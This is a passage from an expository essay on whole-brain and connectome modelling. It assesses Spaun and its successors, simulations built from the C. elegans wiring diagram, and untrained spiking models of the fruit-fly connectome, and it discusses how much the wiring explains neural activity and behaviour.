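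Spaun counts using three memories, which hold the current number, the number of steps required and the number of steps taken. Each step takes about 419 milliseconds, within the human range of 344 plus or minus 135. Response times grow steadily with the number of steps, as they do in people, but this is almost guaranteed because the designers made the model count one step at a time. The length of a step is better evidence that Spaun counts as people do, although the human range is so wide that many models would fall within it.

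The group also compared Spaun's neurons with recordings from animals. During the gambling task, for example, cells in its ventral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, changed their firing much as a rat's do while the rat waits for, approaches and collects a reward. The model led to new predictions too, including that people answering questions about a list should make the most errors on items near the middle but take equally long on every item.

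Spaun needed about 2.5 hours of computing for each simulated second. Just showing it the nine images in the list task takes 2.7 simulated seconds, which meant almost seven hours of computing. In his Manchester thesis, *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, Mundy found that the model was at first a poor fit for the SpiNNaker machine. He worked out ways to cut the memory, computation and message traffic it needed, and showed that it could run in real time, 9,000 times faster than before.

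### What does the work in Spaun

Spaun meets even the stricter standard for cognition because it can remember a list and apply a pattern to new digits. But it does not follow the hybrid path, because its builders understood beforehand how every part was supposed to work.

Spaun's designers chose circular convolution for working memory, wrote the rules for the tasks, and calculated weights to carry them out. Even for the copy-drawing task, they supplied five ways of drawing each digit, which the model blends to suit a new example. Stewart and colleagues say that all the weights in their version were "analytically derived" and not learned. The visual system is a partial exception because it is a spiking version of the deep belief network, a kind of artificial neural network, developed by Geoffrey Hinton, that learns from examples. Spaun's 94% accuracy on handwritten digits therefore depends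 a good deal on ordinary machine learning.

Spaun's layout was guided by brain anatomy. It has about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that anatomists distinguish, connected broadly as they are in the brain, and uses four types of neurotransmitter. Within an area, no connection corresponds to one measured in a brain. A control with rewired connections would probably fail, but that would only show that the calculated weights matter. Testing whether the brain-like layout helped would require a version with the same functions arranged differently. That version might well match Spaun, since the framework is designed to approximate whatever algorithm it is given.

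One worry is that designers can always adjust a model until it matches the data. Eliasmith replies that Spaun's settings stay the same across all eight tasks, so nobody could have picked them to suit one experiment. According to the Science paper, four time constants govern the timing of Spaun's responses, and all four came from measurements of neurotransmitters. These constraints make overfitting less likely and the matches in timing more convincing. However, the designers were still free to choose the algorithms with the tasks in mind.

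Spaun's parts also aren't specific to a task. The same working memory serves for recalling lists, answering questions and finding patterns, and Eliasmith and his co-authors present this flexible coordination as the main thing the model explains. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the components had appeared in earlier models. Combining them was still an achievement, because a memory that works on its own could easily fail when its input comes from a noisy visual system and a basal ganglia circuit switches it on and off.

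The Science paper also says that a biologically plausible rule could learn the weights, and that the group used optimisation because it was more efficient. That makes it more believable that a brain could end up with such weights. But a network that learns to compute a function still needs something to specify that function, and in Spaun the designers did this. The paper acknowledges that the model explains little about how such a system develops from birth.

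Learning is Spaun's clearest limitation. Its weights change only in the gambling task, where it learns from rewards which machine to prefer. This learning doesn't damage its other skills, but the model can't learn a completely new task. It has few concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9, and it can't move its eye or shift its attention to choose what it sees.

### More detailed neurons and a larger Spaun

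Markram, whose models had the opposite strengths, said of Spaun, "It's not a brain model", because its neurons were so simple. The group responded in 2016 with BioSpaun, which replaced the simple neurons in the last stage of the visual system with detailed models of a cortical neuron. Each had 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel, similar in complexity to Blue Brain's neurons. Spaun still recognised 94% of digits. In a separate test, the group used the detailed neurons in a part of the frontal cortex that keeps track of the current task, and performance again did not change.

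This is a fair reply to Markram, but it also suggests the extra detail wasn't necessary for the tasks. In a small test circuit that only had to pass a signal along, the detailed neurons were less accurate than the simple ones, with an error of 0.21 compared with 0.1.

The detail did allow a new kind of experiment, simulating how a drug affects the model's performance. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks the sodium channels that neurons use to produce spikes. With half of these channels blocked in the visual area, digit recognition barely declined. With 72% blocked, it fell to chance. With about 20% blocked in the frontal area, the model lost the information about which task it was doing. It often stopped counting before it reached an answer, and it stopped partway through writing a list. Eliasmith and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and nobody had checked them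 against animals given the drug. A model without ion channels couldn't have produced these predictions, so the detail may be more useful to medicine than to AI.

Duggins and Eliasmith (2022), in *Constructing functional models from biophysically-detailed neurons*, later developed a more general way to make detailed neurons compute. They train the network alongside an "oracle", a parallel system that calculates the correct output. Their model of working memory started at 95% accuracy and forgot with a time constant of 8.5 seconds. Animals on a similar test start between 58% and 99%, with time constants from 2.4 to 71 seconds, ranges so wide that a model could easily fall within them. Because training relies on the oracle, the method still depends heavily on knowing the right computation in advance.

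*Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018), a doctoral thesis, describes a larger version of Spaun that has about 6.6 million neurons and can perform 12 tasks. Its arm can adapt to unfamiliar forces, and its eye accepts colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, which it can sort into 1,000 categories. It recognises characters as accurately as people do, according to Eliasmith's 2023 talk, though its spiking vision system is less accurate than the group's best non-spiking one.

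The most interesting addition is that Spaun 2.0 can follow instructions. In one demonstration from the talk, it was shown 1 becoming 3 and 2 becoming 4, and inferred that the pattern was to add two. It then identified the 7 in the second position of a list, added two to every number in the list to get 6 9 4, and added two to the position number to get 4. The experimenter can also make up a rule on the spot, such as writing a 2 whenever a police car appears. This goes some way beyond the original's fixed set of tasks. However, the instructions combine a small set of operations that the designers built in, so following them doesn't show that the model can learn new operations.

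### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the method, mostly to model particular abilities. *From syllable representation via gesture generation to articulation* (2026) applies it to speech, using groups of neurons to represent the strength and timing of vocal tract movements. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) covers how people store and retrieve words, and Joffe and Eliasmith's *A Biologically Plausible Model of Mental Multiplication* (2026) covers arithmetic. In the speech model, as in Spaun, software computes the connections from functions that the modellers specify.

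In a 2025 paper, Joffe and Eliasmith tested more directly whether the approach can compete as AI. They used semantic pointers, without Spaun's brain-like layout, to attempt ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Their program solved 10.8% of the training puzzles and 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles, compared with an estimated 85% for people. It did much better on simplified versions. On one that used single rows of pixels, it solved 83.1% and beat GPT-4, an older language model, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

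The group's methods had worked well on Raven's matrices, which inspired ARC-AGI. Joffe and Eliasmith say ARC-AGI is harder partly because every task is distinct and the solver has to produce the answer from scratch. The group acknowledged a similar limitation in 2012. Hand-designed operations work well when the designers know what kinds of pattern to expect, but much less well when each problem needs a new operation.

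## The worm: forty years with a complete wiring diagram

Unlike Spaun's designers, modellers of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, start with a real animal's connections and hope to reproduce its behaviour. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet it feeds, mates and flees from danger. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, almost four decades before a comparable map of an adult fly's brain, so they have had longer to study what it can explain than they have had with any other connectome.

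The 1986 diagram was less complete than people often assume. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that it left a major gap in the wiring of the ventral cord, and that earlier attempts to fill the gap assumed without justification that a few traced neurons were typical of the others. Researchers now have fuller maps of both sexes, including the connections to muscle. Even so, the functions of many neurons are still unknown, according to *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024).

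### Worms in software

A group of volunteers started the OpenWorm project in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, cell by cell, with open-source software. They planned to begin with the neurons and muscles for crawling. The project has produced useful tools, including a program that generates worm networks at several levels of detail and a simulator of the worm's soft body in fluid. It has not produced a simulated worm whose wiring generates the normal range of behaviour, and in 2026 Minnick and colleagues described an open project to simulate the whole nematode as still under construction. This is only weak evidence against the usefulness of connectomes, because OpenWorm has had little money. But its members had the wiring diagram from the start, and much of what they lacked was information about how individual neurons behave.

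In 2014 Timothy Busbice, a co-founder of OpenWorm, connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a small Lego robot. Each simulated neuron added up its synapses from active neurons and fired when the total passed a threshold. When the robot's sonar detected a wall, the program activated the simulated nose-touch neurons. It then added up the signals to the muscles on each side of the body and used the totals to drive the left and right wheels. The robot stopped and turned away from obstacles, and news stories described it as a worm's mind in a machine.

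The network was an untrained connectome model. Because worms don't have wheels, Busbice had to invent the rule that turned muscle signals into driving. The connection strengths were also guesses. *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, which describes a later robot, states the usual assumption that larger synapses are stronger on average. Busbice's demonstration also had no rewired control. Gray Walter's tortoises avoided obstacles too, so the behaviour alone is weak evidence about the worm's wiring.

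In 2024, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues described a far more detailed closed-loop model in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*. Their model has 136 biophysically detailed neurons and a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The simulated worm senses the concentration of food around it and swims toward the source in zigzags, much as real worms do.

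The connectome supplied the pattern of connections, but the team had to fit most of the other values. They fitted the ion channels of a few neurons to electrical recordings from the same cells in living worms, and gave similar values to other neurons of the same broad type. They then adjusted the strengths of the connections until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons was about as correlated as in recordings of the same pairs in living worms. They also had to supply numbers for how strongly each motor neuron contracts a muscle. The zigzags therefore show that the worm's wiring is compatible with this behaviour once the missing values are filled in, but not that the wiring produces it. The worm-wired fly in *The digital sphinx* doesn't show that wiring produces behaviour either, because a separately trained network moved its legs.

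### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A more direct test is to put a signal into one neuron of a living worm and see where it goes. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this for most of the neurons in the head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on in response to light and glow more brightly when their calcium rises, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they aimed a brief laser pulse at a single neuron while a microscope recorded the others. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

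The wiring diagram partly predicted which neurons would respond to each other. Directly connected neurons were more likely to do so than neurons several steps apart. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs passed a test for not responding that was as strict as the test for responding.

A synapse count covers only the direct connections between two neurons, but signals can also pass through other neurons. For a fairer comparison, the team simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the connectome, signs from gene expression, and timing from common assumptions. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, though, the agreement, measured by $R^2$, was below zero, even after the team rescaled the predictions to fit the data as well as possible. This means the simulation did worse than ignoring the wiring and guessing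 the average response for every pair.

The team then used an algorithm to find the best strength and sign for every existing connection, without adding new ones. The agreement improved but was still poor.

Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment. The worms were immobilised, and genetic engineering had made them sluggish. They crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong. But an earlier study, from 2021, found no correlation between the wiring and recordings of spontaneous activity, and another team replicated that result a year later, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. The larger organisation doesn't match well either. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, 2024) compared clusters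 of densely wired neurons with clusters of neurons that signal to each other. The two matched only in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ.

### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also signal to cells they don't touch by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, and any neuron with the right receptor can respond. An electron microscope doesn't show which neurons communicate this way.

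The clearest case in the 2023 experiment is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing connections, all of them weak. When Randi and colleagues stimulated RID, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the simulation predicted that none would. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. In mutant worms that couldn't release peptides normally, the neurons' responses shrank or disappeared.

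The team found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate only outside synapses. Many of their signals arrived as quickly as other signals, some in less than a second. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drafted a map of possible peptide signals by combining gene expression with laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. The map has more links per neuron than the synaptic connectome, though many of these possible links may rarely carry a signal.

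Peptides cannot explain the whole mismatch, because the wiring still predicted the mutants' responses poorly, though better than those of ordinary worms. Another cause is that the apparent sign of a connection, excitatory or inhibitory, can be misleading. A temperature-sensing neuron called AFD can inhibit its partner AIY through one transmitter, but its overall effect is to excite AIY, because it also releases a peptide. Neurons can also change roles. Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded from moving worms and found that some neurons encoded different aspects of behaviour when the animal's internal state changed (*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, 2023). A connection that was silent in an immobilised worm might therefore work in a hungry one.

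### One diagram, many kinds of behaviour

Even a perfect map of every synapse and peptide would not be enough to predict the worm's neural activity, because the same connections can produce very different activity if the neurons respond differently to their inputs.

Suppose neurons A and B inhibit each other through connections of strength 1. Most worm neurons don't spike, so each has a smoothly varying level of activity, which moves toward

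$$r_A = g_A\,[I_A - r_B]_+, \qquad r_B = g_B\,[I_B - r_A]_+$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two neurons' activities, $I_A$ and $I_B$ are steady inputs from elsewhere, and the brackets replace any negative number with zero. The gains $g_A$ and $g_B$ measure how strongly each neuron responds to its net input, and a connectome doesn't record them.

If both inputs are 10 and both gains are 0.5, each neuron settles at about 3.3 wherever it starts, because 0.5 × (10 − 3.3) is about 3.3. The effect of a brief push to either neuron soon fades. If both gains are 2, whichever neuron gets ahead shuts the other off. If A gets ahead, it rises to 20, which leaves B with a net input of −10 and no activity. A strong enough push to B would reverse this, and the pair would stay reversed after the push ended. The same wiring can therefore store a choice when the gains are high, but not when they are low.

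| Gains of A and B | A settles at | B settles at | A settles here if its input rises to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.4 and 0.25 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 2 and 2 | 20 or 0 | 0 or 20 | 32 or 0 |

Suppose a researcher can record only A. A reading of 3.3 rules out the memory circuit but fits both the top row and the middle row, where B is half as active. Raising A's input to 16 separates those two cases. In this model, the two readings of A are enough to work out both gains, and therefore B's activity, but only if the researcher knows the connection strengths. If B's connection to A were half as strong and B had twice the gain, B would be twice as active and A would behave exactly the same.

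In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of this for large networks. A simulated "teacher" network stood in for a real brain. They gave a "student" network the same connections, but not the teacher's gains or other single-neuron properties, and trained it to match the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons. With only a small sample, the student could predict the activity of the remaining neurons well above chance, but it failed to do so when it wasn't given the connectome. The sample size needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns in it), not on the number of neurons. Two of the teachers used wiring from real fly circuits.

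An earlier version, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2024), reports that the connectome often leaves neural activity undetermined, even in networks that perform a specific task. Worm modellers had already met this problem. For *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* (2013), researchers took from the worm's connectome a small circuit linking chemical-sensing neurons to the motor neurons of the neck. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the missing values that would make a simulated worm steer toward salt. Repeated searches produced models that didn't all steer by the same mechanism.

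The theory is encouraging because it suggests that researchers could record a modest number of neurons and infer the others. However, the student network had exactly the same connections as the teacher. A worm's connectome omits peptide signals, so a student trained on a worm might end up with the wrong gains as it compensates for the missing signals.

Leifer's group at Princeton, which ran the 2023 experiment, has since tried something similar on the worm. According to The Transmitter, the group trained a model on part of the stimulation data and tested it on the rest, allowing signals to travel only along the connectome. The model predicted most of the responses, including many between neurons without a direct connection. Models with scrambled wiring, or with no wiring constraint, did poorly. This is the best evidence so far that the worm's wiring matters for its activity, and it suggests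 that peptides carry only a fraction of the signals. The group's earlier attempt to fit the connection strengths relied on simplifying assumptions, which may be why it did worse. But the newer model also needed many recordings of the activity it was supposed to explain, so the method doesn't work from the wiring diagram alone.

Knowing how signals travel in a worm may also be of little use to an engineer. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage to perform tasks. Randomised networks of the same size often did better. Real wiring gave no dependable advantage, which counts against the weak form of the hybrid path. But the results varied a lot with the configuration and with how researchers had measured the connections, so they don't show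 that worm wiring is bad for computing in general.

### Whether the worm is a special case

Defenders of connectomes can reply that the worm is an unusually hard animal to start with. In a large brain, thousands of similar neurons may share a job, so their individual differences may average out, but in a worm one pair of cells may do the job. Randi and colleagues confirmed that activating the pair called AVA makes a worm reverse more often. If a modeller gets AVA's gain wrong, no similar cells can average out the error. Peptides may also matter more in a worm because they have only a short distance to drift. Randi and colleagues suggest that larger mammalian brains might limit the peptides' speed and reach.

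This reply is plausible, but worms seem to tolerate more variation in single cells than it implies. Brennan and Proekt (2017), in *Universality of macroscopic neuronal dynamics in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that the activity of individual neurons differs consistently from worm to worm, but the brain's combined activity follows a common pattern. They used this pattern to predict when different worms would switch from one behaviour to another. A modeller may therefore not need to get every cell exactly right, at least to reproduce the main features of movement.

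Evidence from flies is mixed. Untrained models of fly wiring have done better than models of the worm's. Fly brains have several hundred times as many neurons, but that may not be the reason, because the fly models also draw on more detailed knowledge of some circuits, and many fly neurons spike. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientist Timothy Currier describes recordings from the fly's visual system in which pairs of cell types with similar connections didn't necessarily respond to similar images. Mice appear to have many silent synapses, which are visible in a map but don't pass on signals.

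Averaging also helps only with errors that differ from cell to cell. If a modeller gives a whole class of neurons the wrong sign or gain, adding more neurons of that class will not correct the error.

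## The fruit-fly connectome run without training

The simplest models of the whole fly brain are untrained and give every neuron the same threshold and time constants. They have predicted the outcomes of many real experiments, at least on short pathways from the senses to the muscles. The worm results had made this seem unlikely, because using the same values for every neuron could easily produce errors shared by whole classes of cells.

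### Three maps of the adult fly

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from 2026. The map doesn't include the ventral nerve cord, and it only partly covers the descending neurons that run from the brain to the cord.

Two maps published in 2026 cover both the brain and the nerve cord. The Brain And Nerve Cord connectome (BANC), from another female, appeared in *Nature* in June. MaleCNS, from a male, appeared in *Cell* in September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes MaleCNS as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

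| Map | Sex | Coverage | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | female | brain | 139,255 | over 50 million |
| BANC | female | brain and nerve cord | about 166,000 | about 36 million |
| MaleCNS | male | brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | about 125 million |

The BANC figures describe the version that Minnick and colleagues simulated. Their network of 172,433 units includes 6,404 labeled in the map as glia or other non-neuronal cells, but these have only 0.07% of the output synapses.

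MaleCNS has over three times as many synapses as BANC for about the same number of neurons. Much of the difference probably comes from the software that finds synapses in the images. In BANC, a Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing synapses on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of a whole fly brain. Such differences affect simulations that turn synapse counts directly into connection strengths.

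The BANC map also suggests that much of the control of behaviour is local. Sensory neurons in a body part mainly influence motor neurons in the same part, and the central brain connects only weakly to these loops. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, suggests that the central regions may act as "supervisors" (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

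### From synapse counts to spikes

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from an earlier release of FlyWire. All of them are identical integrate-and-fire neurons, which follow two equations:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = -(v - v_{\text{rest}}) + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage and $g$ is the input from its synapses. The resting voltage $v_{\text{rest}}$ is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45. The time constants are 20 milliseconds for the voltage ($\tau_m$) and 5 for the synaptic input ($\tau_s$). When a neuron spikes, each of its synapses adds 0.275 millivolts to the receiving neuron's $g$ if the sender is excitatory, or subtracts 0.275 if it is inhibitory. The effect arrives 1.8 milliseconds later. After spiking, a neuron returns to its resting voltage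 and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose a neuron is at rest when a single spike arrives through $n$ excitatory synapses. The neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire. Its $g$ jumps to $0.275n$ but fades much faster than the voltage can respond. Solving the two equations gives the rise in voltage after $t$ milliseconds:

$$v(t) - v_{\text{rest}} = \frac{0.275\,n}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

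The 3 is (20 − 5)/5, calculated from the time constants. The rise peaks after about 9.2 milliseconds, at 15.7% of the initial jump in $g$, or about 0.0433 millivolts per synapse. Dividing 7 by 0.0433 gives 161.6, so the spike has to arrive through at least 162 synapses to make the neuron fire.

Few connections are anywhere near that strong. The average connection in the BANC network has three synapses, which would raise the voltage by about 0.13 millivolts. A resting neuron would need more than 50 such inputs at the same moment to fire. But a neuron that fires steadily 100 times a second needs only about 50 synapses to make its target fire, because each spike arrives before the effect of the last one has faded and adds to it.

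Shiu and colleagues took all the constants except the 0.275 millivolts from earlier models and recordings. They chose that value so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, its extendable mouthparts. The model's MN9 response to sugar is therefore not much of a prediction, since they set the constant to produce it. But they didn't adjust anything to determine which neurons would carry the signal or how the other senses would affect it.

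The constant's exact value did not matter much. Raising it by 30% cut the accuracy of the model's predictions from 91% to 88%, and lowering it by 30% cut accuracy to 85%, though the group adjusted the sensory input to compensate.

### Predictions about feeding and grooming

The group first checked that the response to sugar depended on the wiring. The real network activated MN9 in all 100 simulations. When the group shuffled the connection strengths, only 1 simulation in 100 did so.

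Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger extension of the proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9. The model was less reliable at predicting which types were necessary. Living flies need five of the ten for a normal response to sugar, but in the simulation only three of those five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% when silenced.

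The most impressive prediction was about Ir94e neurons, a poorly understood class of taste neurons. Earlier work had suggested they help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, they inhibited MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. The group then used light to switch on the same neurons in living flies. The flies extended their mouthparts less often for weak sugar water but still responded to strong sugar water. Switching on the bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both. Nobody had designed the model to produce this difference between the two types of neuron, so it is good evidence that a model with copied wiring can reveal a function its builders didn't know about.

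The model also predicted that sugar and water activate many of the same neurons. At matched levels of MN9 activity, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. When the group silenced neurons to test which types were necessary for responding to water, the model was right about five of the six types it had predicted to be necessary and four of the five it had predicted to be unnecessary.

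Flies groom their antennae when something disturbs them. When the researchers activated 147 simulated touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae, the model identified the main neurons of the known grooming circuit. Two groups of these touch neurons connect to the same relay neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the group with 103 strongly activated the relay in the simulation, though the synapse counts alone would probably suggest that both should. Recordings from living flies showed the same result. The simulation suggests that three inhibitory neurons block the weaker signal, but the researchers hadn't yet tested this in flies.

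Some of the failures have a clear cause. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. In living flies, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which would release the rest of the circuit. This can't work in the model unless the second neuron is already firing. The model also wrongly predicted that the Usnea cell type would have no effect on feeding. Blocking a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides impaired feeding much as silencing the cells did, so Usnea may act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

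The results also depend on knowing what each transmitter does. Glutamate can excite or inhibit fly neurons, and the group assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, bitter taste and Ir94e no longer suppressed feeding, so the group would have missed their best discovery.

### What the 95% figure measures

People often describe this model as 95% accurate. Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a company that connected the model to a simulated body in 2026. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes a post by the company's co-founder saying that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix, let it control virtual body* (2026), a repost of a Futurism article, repeats the number.

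Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions in the 2024 paper agreed with experiments, which Scientific American reported as "more than 90%". The 95% figure, which appears in the posts without explanation, most likely comes from one part of the study. In that part, the group activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and checked whether the proboscis extended.

| | Living flies extended | Living flies did not |
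|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But 92 types caused no extension in living flies, so always predicting "no extension" would have scored 87%. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that did cause extension, with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. Excluding this screen, 84% of its predictions were correct.

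An accuracy of 84% is still remarkable for a model with one adjustable constant. But that figure covers feeding and grooming circuits that scientists already knew a good deal about, and most of the predictions concern whether a neuron responds or matters, not how strongly. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right. Randi and colleagues gave the worm simulation the harder task of predicting the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons. Fly wiring may explain more than worm wiring does, but the fly model's better record doesn't prove it.

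### Fifteen pathways with criteria set in advance

Minnick and colleagues applied the same equations and constants to BANC, which let them follow signals from the brain into the nerve cord. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down in advance what would count as success. A pathway had to activate its target, lose most of its effect when they shuffled the wiring, and meet a criterion based on what the living animal does.

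| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar activates MN9; bitter suppresses that response; one type of looming detector activates the giant fibre, alone and together with a second type; two types of steering neuron activate the legs on their own side; a grooming neuron activates the front legs |
| Passed with conditions (4) | The giant fibre reaches the jumping muscle's motor neuron after the group adds an electrical link; another steering neuron works only with background activity and only from the left; a walking neuron reduces leg activity instead of raising it; a backward-walking neuron reaches the legs, but the model can't show the direction |
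| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; the second type of looming detector alone at the standard input rate; a visual neuron for retreating; a visual neuron for courtship |

The success with bitter taste surprised the group, who had predicted in writing that the simulation would fail because the most direct routes from the bitter-sensing neurons to MN9 are mostly excitatory. The copied circuit worked even though its builders had misjudged it, which is roughly what people on the hybrid path hope will happen.

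The two steering results counted as passes, but they don't show that the simulated fly would turn the right way. The criterion was that activating a neuron on one side should raise the activity of the legs on that side. In the simulated body, legs with more activity take longer steps, which turns the fly away from that side, whereas living flies turn toward it. One of these neurons, DNa02, steers a living fly by shortening the steps on its own side. A silent network can't reproduce this because its leg neurons have no activity to reduce.

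The group therefore gave every neuron a little random input, about two pulses a second. DNa02 then lowered the activity of the legs on its own side, as in living flies, though the effect fell just short of the margin set in advance. However, the response to sugar became too weak to pass. These results suggest that a realistic network needs different amounts of background activity in different places.

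The response to sugar was already weak. MN9 fired about twice a second when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, and didn't fire at all when they fired 100 times a second. In the model of Shiu and colleagues, 100 times a second was enough to produce 80% of MN9's maximum response. Water also activated MN9 in that model but not in this one. A likely reason is that BANC records fewer synapses than FlyWire, so a constant chosen for FlyWire makes BANC's connections too weak.

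Minnick and colleagues summarise the results with the rule of thumb that a pathway can activate its target if it supplies about 2% or more of the target's input synapses. The sugar pathway supplies 7.6% of MN9's input through 38 relay neurons. The two types of looming detector supply 6.5% and 2.2% of the giant fibre's input, and the type that supplies 2.2% had to fire faster to activate it. Seven pathways that supply 0.03% or less had no effect.

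This rule could help researchers decide which parts of a connectome to trust, but it is based on only a handful of pathways, very few of them between 0.03% and 2%. The 2% boundary also depends on the model's threshold and synapse strength. When the group added the missing electrical link to the giant fibre's pathway, the weakest version that worked brought the pathway's share to 7.9%, so 2% may not be enough for a pathway that relies on a single neuron. The group proposes testing the rule in living flies.

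### What the wiring contributed to navigation

To test navigation, the group connected the network to a simulated fly body with two hand-written rules. Every 50 milliseconds, an input rule converted odours and dark shapes into the firing of sensory neurons. An output rule then converted the firing of the leg motor neurons and the mushroom body's output neurons into steps and turns.

The scores of 95% with the real wiring and 18% with shuffled wiring are averages for 20 untrained simulated flies. Each fly explored nine arenas with 32 odour sources in total, many of them behind walls. The worst fly with real wiring reached 27 sources, while the best with shuffled wiring reached 11.

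However, the output rule does much of the work. To turn the fly toward a smell, it shortens the steps of the legs on the side where the smell is stronger. It multiplies their length by

$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

and keeps the result between 0.3 and 1. The interface calculates $e$, the strength of the turn, from the difference in smell between the two sides. It is very sensitive, since a difference of 0.4% is enough to bring $e$ close to its maximum of 1. The network supplies only $v$, the valence. This is the activity of the output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, divided by a constant.

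The group also tested the flies in a smaller arena with three sources. The table shows the multiplier for each valence when $e$ is 1.

| Fly | Valence | Step multiplier | Sources reached, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 1.41 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| No mushroom body, valence fixed by hand | 0.70 | 0.44 | 3.00 |
| Shuffled wiring | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| No mushroom body | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

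A fly without a mushroom body did as well as an intact one when the group replaced the mushroom body's valence signal with a constant half the normal size. The real signal was almost constant too, with the mushroom body's average output staying between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per time step across all 180 runs in the nine arenas. During navigation, the mushroom body was therefore in effect sending a constant "approach" signal, and the interface determined where the fly went.

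The comparison with shuffled wiring is still evidence that the connectome preserves a working pathway, but not that the connectome can navigate. A signal has to pass through four layers of connections to get from the nose to the mushroom body's output, and it has to activate the approach neurons more than the avoidance neurons. With real wiring it did both, while with shuffled wiring the output was only 7.5 spikes per step.

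The walking isn't evidence about the wiring either, because the motor neurons only adjusted the size of the body model's ready-made steps, and flies with shuffled wiring still moved 99.6% of the time. In the replay experiment, flies repeated recorded leg commands without using their senses and reached 2% of the sources. This shows that the task required sensory feedback and couldn't be solved by following a fixed route. But it tells us little about the connectome, because any controller that steers by smell would fail if it lost its senses and started in a different direction.

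A cleaner test left out the turning rules. The group activated single descending neurons and let only the leg motor neurons control the steps. Activating the left copy of a steering neuron called DNa01 turned the fly 116 degrees to the left, and activating the right copy turned it 150 degrees to the right, the same directions as in living flies. With shuffled wiring, the fly turned left in both cases. But even with the real wiring, the fly turned the correct way only when the smell neurons were also active. In an otherwise silent network, activating the left DNa01 turned the fly 219 degrees to the right.

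### Learning to avoid an odour

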